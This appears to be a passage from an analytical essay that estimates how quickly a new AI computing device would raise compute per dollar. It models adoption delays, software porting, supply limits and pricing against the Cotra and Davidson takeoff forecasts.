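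Some jumps affected only one kind of use. With the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, the speed of sending a very short message jumped by roughly 2,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. But the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. A new AI device could similarly be far better than existing hardware for small models but no better for large ones.

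Of these cases, the cotton gin comes closest to an example of slow adoption. Eli Whitney's 1793 machine may have raised the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day by 10 to 25 years' worth of progress. But people seem to have kept using other methods for at least sixty years, and American cotton production grew about as fast before the machine as after it.

New technologies often changed the rate of progress as well. Grace counts 15 measures whose growth rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, but rose by 5.7 kelvin a year after researchers found a new family of materials in the 1980s. Slow adoption could hide the initial jump from a new computing device, but if the device kept improving faster than GPUs, buyers would still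 benefit later.

Delay can make a jump larger. Early aeroplanes were about as fast as ocean liners, but they could not cross the Atlantic without stopping. When they first did so in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the liners, so the record for crossing speed jumped. Unfinished software could have the same effect. If a new device doubled its compute per dollar every year while GPUs improved 1.4-fold a year, each year of waiting for a usable compiler would increase its lead by 43%. After three years the lead would be 2.9 times as large. But the maker would have to pay for those improvements without any sales, which few start-ups could do for long.

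### New hardware in forecasts of AI takeoff

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model estimates when companies will be able to afford the computing needed to train transformative AI. It bases the amount needed partly on comparisons with the human brain. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar, 2023) reports that Cotra assumed the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years from 2025 to 2100. She assumed this partly because new technologies, such as optical computing and three-dimensional circuits, would probably bring further improvements, and partly because an earlier, faster trend had lasted through several changes of hardware.

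In Cotra's forecast, new paradigms therefore help sustain a smooth trend. She allows for chips running below their peak speed, but includes no separate delay for moving software to a new device. She called her hardware prices the least robust numbers in her report. A group of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, expected prices to halve only every 4.1 years between 2024 and 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar attribute the long-run difference mostly to disagreement about whether technologies like optical computing will make computing much cheaper.

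Tom Davidson's compute-centric model, from the *Takeoff speeds report*, simulates how research and investment improve both chips and software during a takeoff. It includes a hardware adoption delay, the time between designing a chip and releasing it commercially. Davidson's best guess is one year. His cautious value is 2.5 years, roughly the time needed to build a factory, and his aggressive value is zero, for designs that existing production lines can make immediately. After release, it still takes months or years to make enough chips to matter.

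This delay covers manufacturing, with no separate allowance for porting. Open Philanthropy, which published Davidson's summary, explains that AI developers in his framework improve and scale up current methods instead of discovering new kinds of algorithm, so the framework does not cover devices like Microsoft's optical computer, which need a new kind of model. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that John Crox compared Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts with later data in 2025 and found that both had underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute. Effective compute also includes growth in spending and better software, so the error is weak evidence about new hardware.

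Davidson and colleagues, writing for the research organisation Forethought, describe a feedback loop in chip technology. AI systems take over the research done at companies such as Nvidia and TSMC and design better chips that existing factories can make. Companies then use these chips to run more and better AI researchers. Historically, each doubling of research effort on hardware led to about five doublings of performance per dollar. Davidson and colleagues think there is roughly a 65% chance that this loop could keep accelerating by itself.

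Davidson and colleagues include two delays in the loop. The first is the months it takes to fit new technology into factories, and the second is the time it takes to make a large stock of chips. Factories can start printing a new design within weeks, but they would need about a year to make as many chips as already exist. Davidson and colleagues discuss porting only in an appendix, where they say that algorithms adapted to new hardware would have some of the longest delays in software research. They expect such algorithms to contribute only a small part of progress, and they expect better AI to shorten the delays.

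That is reasonable for new digital chips, but less so for a new paradigm. Davidson and colleagues think a millionfold improvement is possible, but only about a hundredfold comes from the current paradigm. The remaining factor of 10,000 requires different hardware, and the devices with the largest potential gains tend to need new models.

The choice of trend also affects whether a new device counts as a jump:

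| Yearly growth in compute per dollar | Source | A tenfold gain equals | Gain equal to ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | Epoch AI's measured trend | 5.8 years | 54-fold |
| 40% | Assumed in the example below | 6.8 years | 29-fold |
| 32% | Cotra's forecast | 8.3 years | 16-fold |
| 18% | Superforecasters' forecast | 13.6 years | 5.4-fold |

AI Impacts counts a jump as a substantial discontinuity if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. A tenfold gain in compute per dollar that reached everyone immediately would meet that standard only on the superforecasters' trend. The faster GPUs improve, the larger the gain a new device needs to qualify.

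### Four years of adoption

Suppose buyers spend a share s of their money on the new device and the rest on GPUs. As in the switching rule, r is the device's full advantage and e is the fraction of it that the software reaches. The average compute per dollar of new purchases, relative to GPUs, is

1 − s + s × e × r.

If buyers spend $5 of every $100 on a device with ten times the compute per dollar, and its software achieves half of that, the $5 buys as much compute as $25 did before. The other $95 buys the same amount as before, so average compute per dollar rises to 1.2 times its earlier level.

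The table shows the effect over four years of a device ten times better than GPUs, assuming that GPUs improve 1.4-fold each year and the device improves at the same rate. Extra progress is the gain beyond the ordinary trend, measured in years of that trend. The last column compares the total AI computing in use with what it would have been without the device, assuming that the amount of computing sold would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold each year, the current rate according to Epoch AI.

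| Year | Share of spending (s) | Fraction achieved (e) | Average for new purchases | Extra progress that year | All computing in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 years | 1.1 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.7 | 2.5 | 2.2 years | 1.9 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.9 | 5.8 | 2.5 years | 4.3 |
| 4 | 100% | 1 | 10 | 1.6 years | 7.7 |

Overnight adoption would bring a jump of 6.8 years of progress. Here the same total gain arrives over four years, and no single year brings more than 2.5 years of extra progress. Buyers would notice very rapid improvement, but AI Impacts would not count any single year as a substantial jump. Old chips delay the benefit only slightly, because sales grow so fast that old chips soon make up a small part of the total.

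Only the growth rates are based on measurements, and 1.4 is near the bottom of Epoch's range. The device's lead and the yearly values of s and e are guesses. Tests on digital chips from AMD and Huawei make an early e of about one-third to two-thirds plausible, but nobody has comparable figures for an analog or photonic device. The shares of spending are even less certain. If the device did not improve after its release, its lead would shrink from 10 to 3.6 by the fourth year.

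### Software or supply

The table doesn't show how much of the delay comes from lock-in. Buyers might spend only 5% of their money on the device in the first year because they can't port their software, or because the factory can't make any more. Changing one input at a time separates these effects:

| Case | Average in years 1 to 4 | Most extra progress in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption, software improves gradually | 1.2, 2.5, 5.8, 10 | 2.5 years |
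| Slow adoption, perfect software from the start | 1.45, 3.25, 6.4, 10 | 2.4 years |
| Everyone buys at once, software improves gradually | 5, 7, 9, 10 | 4.8 years |
| Everyone buys at once, perfect software from the start | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 6.8 years |

If supply limits sales, perfect software would bring the gains forward a little but leave them just as spread out. Buyers who spent the same amount each year would get only about 6% more computing over the four years. But if the factory could supply everyone and only poor software held buyers back, perfect software would turn a gradual rise into a jump of almost seven years. Faster porting, for example by AI agents, could therefore make a large difference if software is the limit, but almost none if supply is.

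The device's maker might also speed up adoption. Suppose Nvidia bought the design, connected it to CUDA and sold it as quickly as Blackwell, which went from no recorded sales to 72% of spending in a year. Even if the software reached only 70% of the device's potential, the average would rise to 5.3, or about five years of extra progress in one year. Nvidia would have to make the device in Blackwell's volumes immediately.

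Slow adoption flattens very large gains too, but less completely. With the same shares of spending and the same software, the results for larger leads are:

| Device's lead | Jump if everyone switched overnight | Most extra progress in one year | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.8 years | 2.5 years | Year 3 |
| 100 times | 13.7 years | 5.0 years | Year 2 |
| 1,000 times | 20.5 years | 9.7 years | Year 1 |

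A hundredfold device would bring a substantial jump if everyone adopted it at once, but at this pace no year comes close to the ten-year standard. A thousandfold device almost reaches the standard in its first year, even though buyers spend only 5% of their money on it and waste half its speed. Buyers would also have a much stronger reason to adopt a thousandfold device quickly, so these spending shares are probably too low for it.

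### One laboratory with the whole supply

A single company can gain far more than the market average. Suppose one frontier laboratory accounts for 5% of spending on AI chips and buys the entire first year's supply. The market average still rises only to 1.2, but the laboratory's new purchases do five times as much work per dollar, equal to 4.8 years of progress. If its engineers had tuned the software to 90% beforehand, the gain would be ninefold, or 6.5 years, nearly the full jump.

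The laboratory would also still have its old chips. If it had planned to double its computing capacity that year by buying GPUs, spending the same money on the new hardware, with the half-tuned software, would bring its total to six times the old capacity, or three times what it had planned.

This would be a large advantage over competitors, but it might not last long. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, mostly because companies use more chips and train for longer. A fivefold gain in compute per dollar equals nearly five years of price improvement, but only one year of growth in training compute. A competitor with enough money could match the gain by buying more GPUs, if it could find the chips and the power to run them.

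### Who keeps the gain

The calculation above assumes that the maker passes the whole advantage on to buyers. The maker might instead raise the price and keep most of the gain as profit. Suppose a GPU costs $30,000 and a new device does ten times as much work. At $30,000, the device gives buyers ten times the compute per dollar, but at $150,000 it gives them only twice as much. At the higher price, the average over the four years would be 1, 1.1, 1.5 and 2, and no single year would add a full year of extra progress.

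The higher price would also make lock-in worse. In the first year, when the software reaches only half of the device's speed, a buyer paying $150,000 would get no more compute per dollar than from a GPU and would have no reason to port anything. The maker would probably have to charge early customers less and raise the price as the software improved. But if it could make only a few devices, a handful of rich laboratories might bid up the price anyway. The *Takeoff speeds report* similarly mentions that strong demand for AI chips could push the price of computing back up, but it does not estimate the size of the effect.

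A hyperscaler that developed the device for itself would get it at cost. Its own computing would become much cheaper, but it could still charge cloud customers just under the price of a GPU, so outside buyers might see little change in compute per dollar for years.

Nvidia's high margins would also let it respond by cutting prices. If it halved its prices when the new device went on sale, each dollar spent on GPUs would immediately buy twice as much compute. The first-year average would rise to 2.15 instead of 1.2, giving 2.3 years of extra progress, nearly all of which would require no porting.

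The same price cut would slow the move to the new device. Its lead over GPUs in compute per dollar would fall from tenfold to fivefold, or to 2.5-fold if software reached half the device's speed, so fewer buyers could recover the cost of porting. Compute per dollar would rise sooner, but the rest of the gain might take longer.

Nvidia has had little reason to cut prices sharply so far. Epoch estimates that the H100's price fell only 13%, from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, even though Google was by then making a chip that looked almost six times as good per dollar. Nvidia has reason to keep prices high because it still can't meet demand for its newest products and because leaving CUDA would be expensive for its customers. A large price cut would become more likely once a rival could supply enough devices to take a substantial part of Nvidia's sales.
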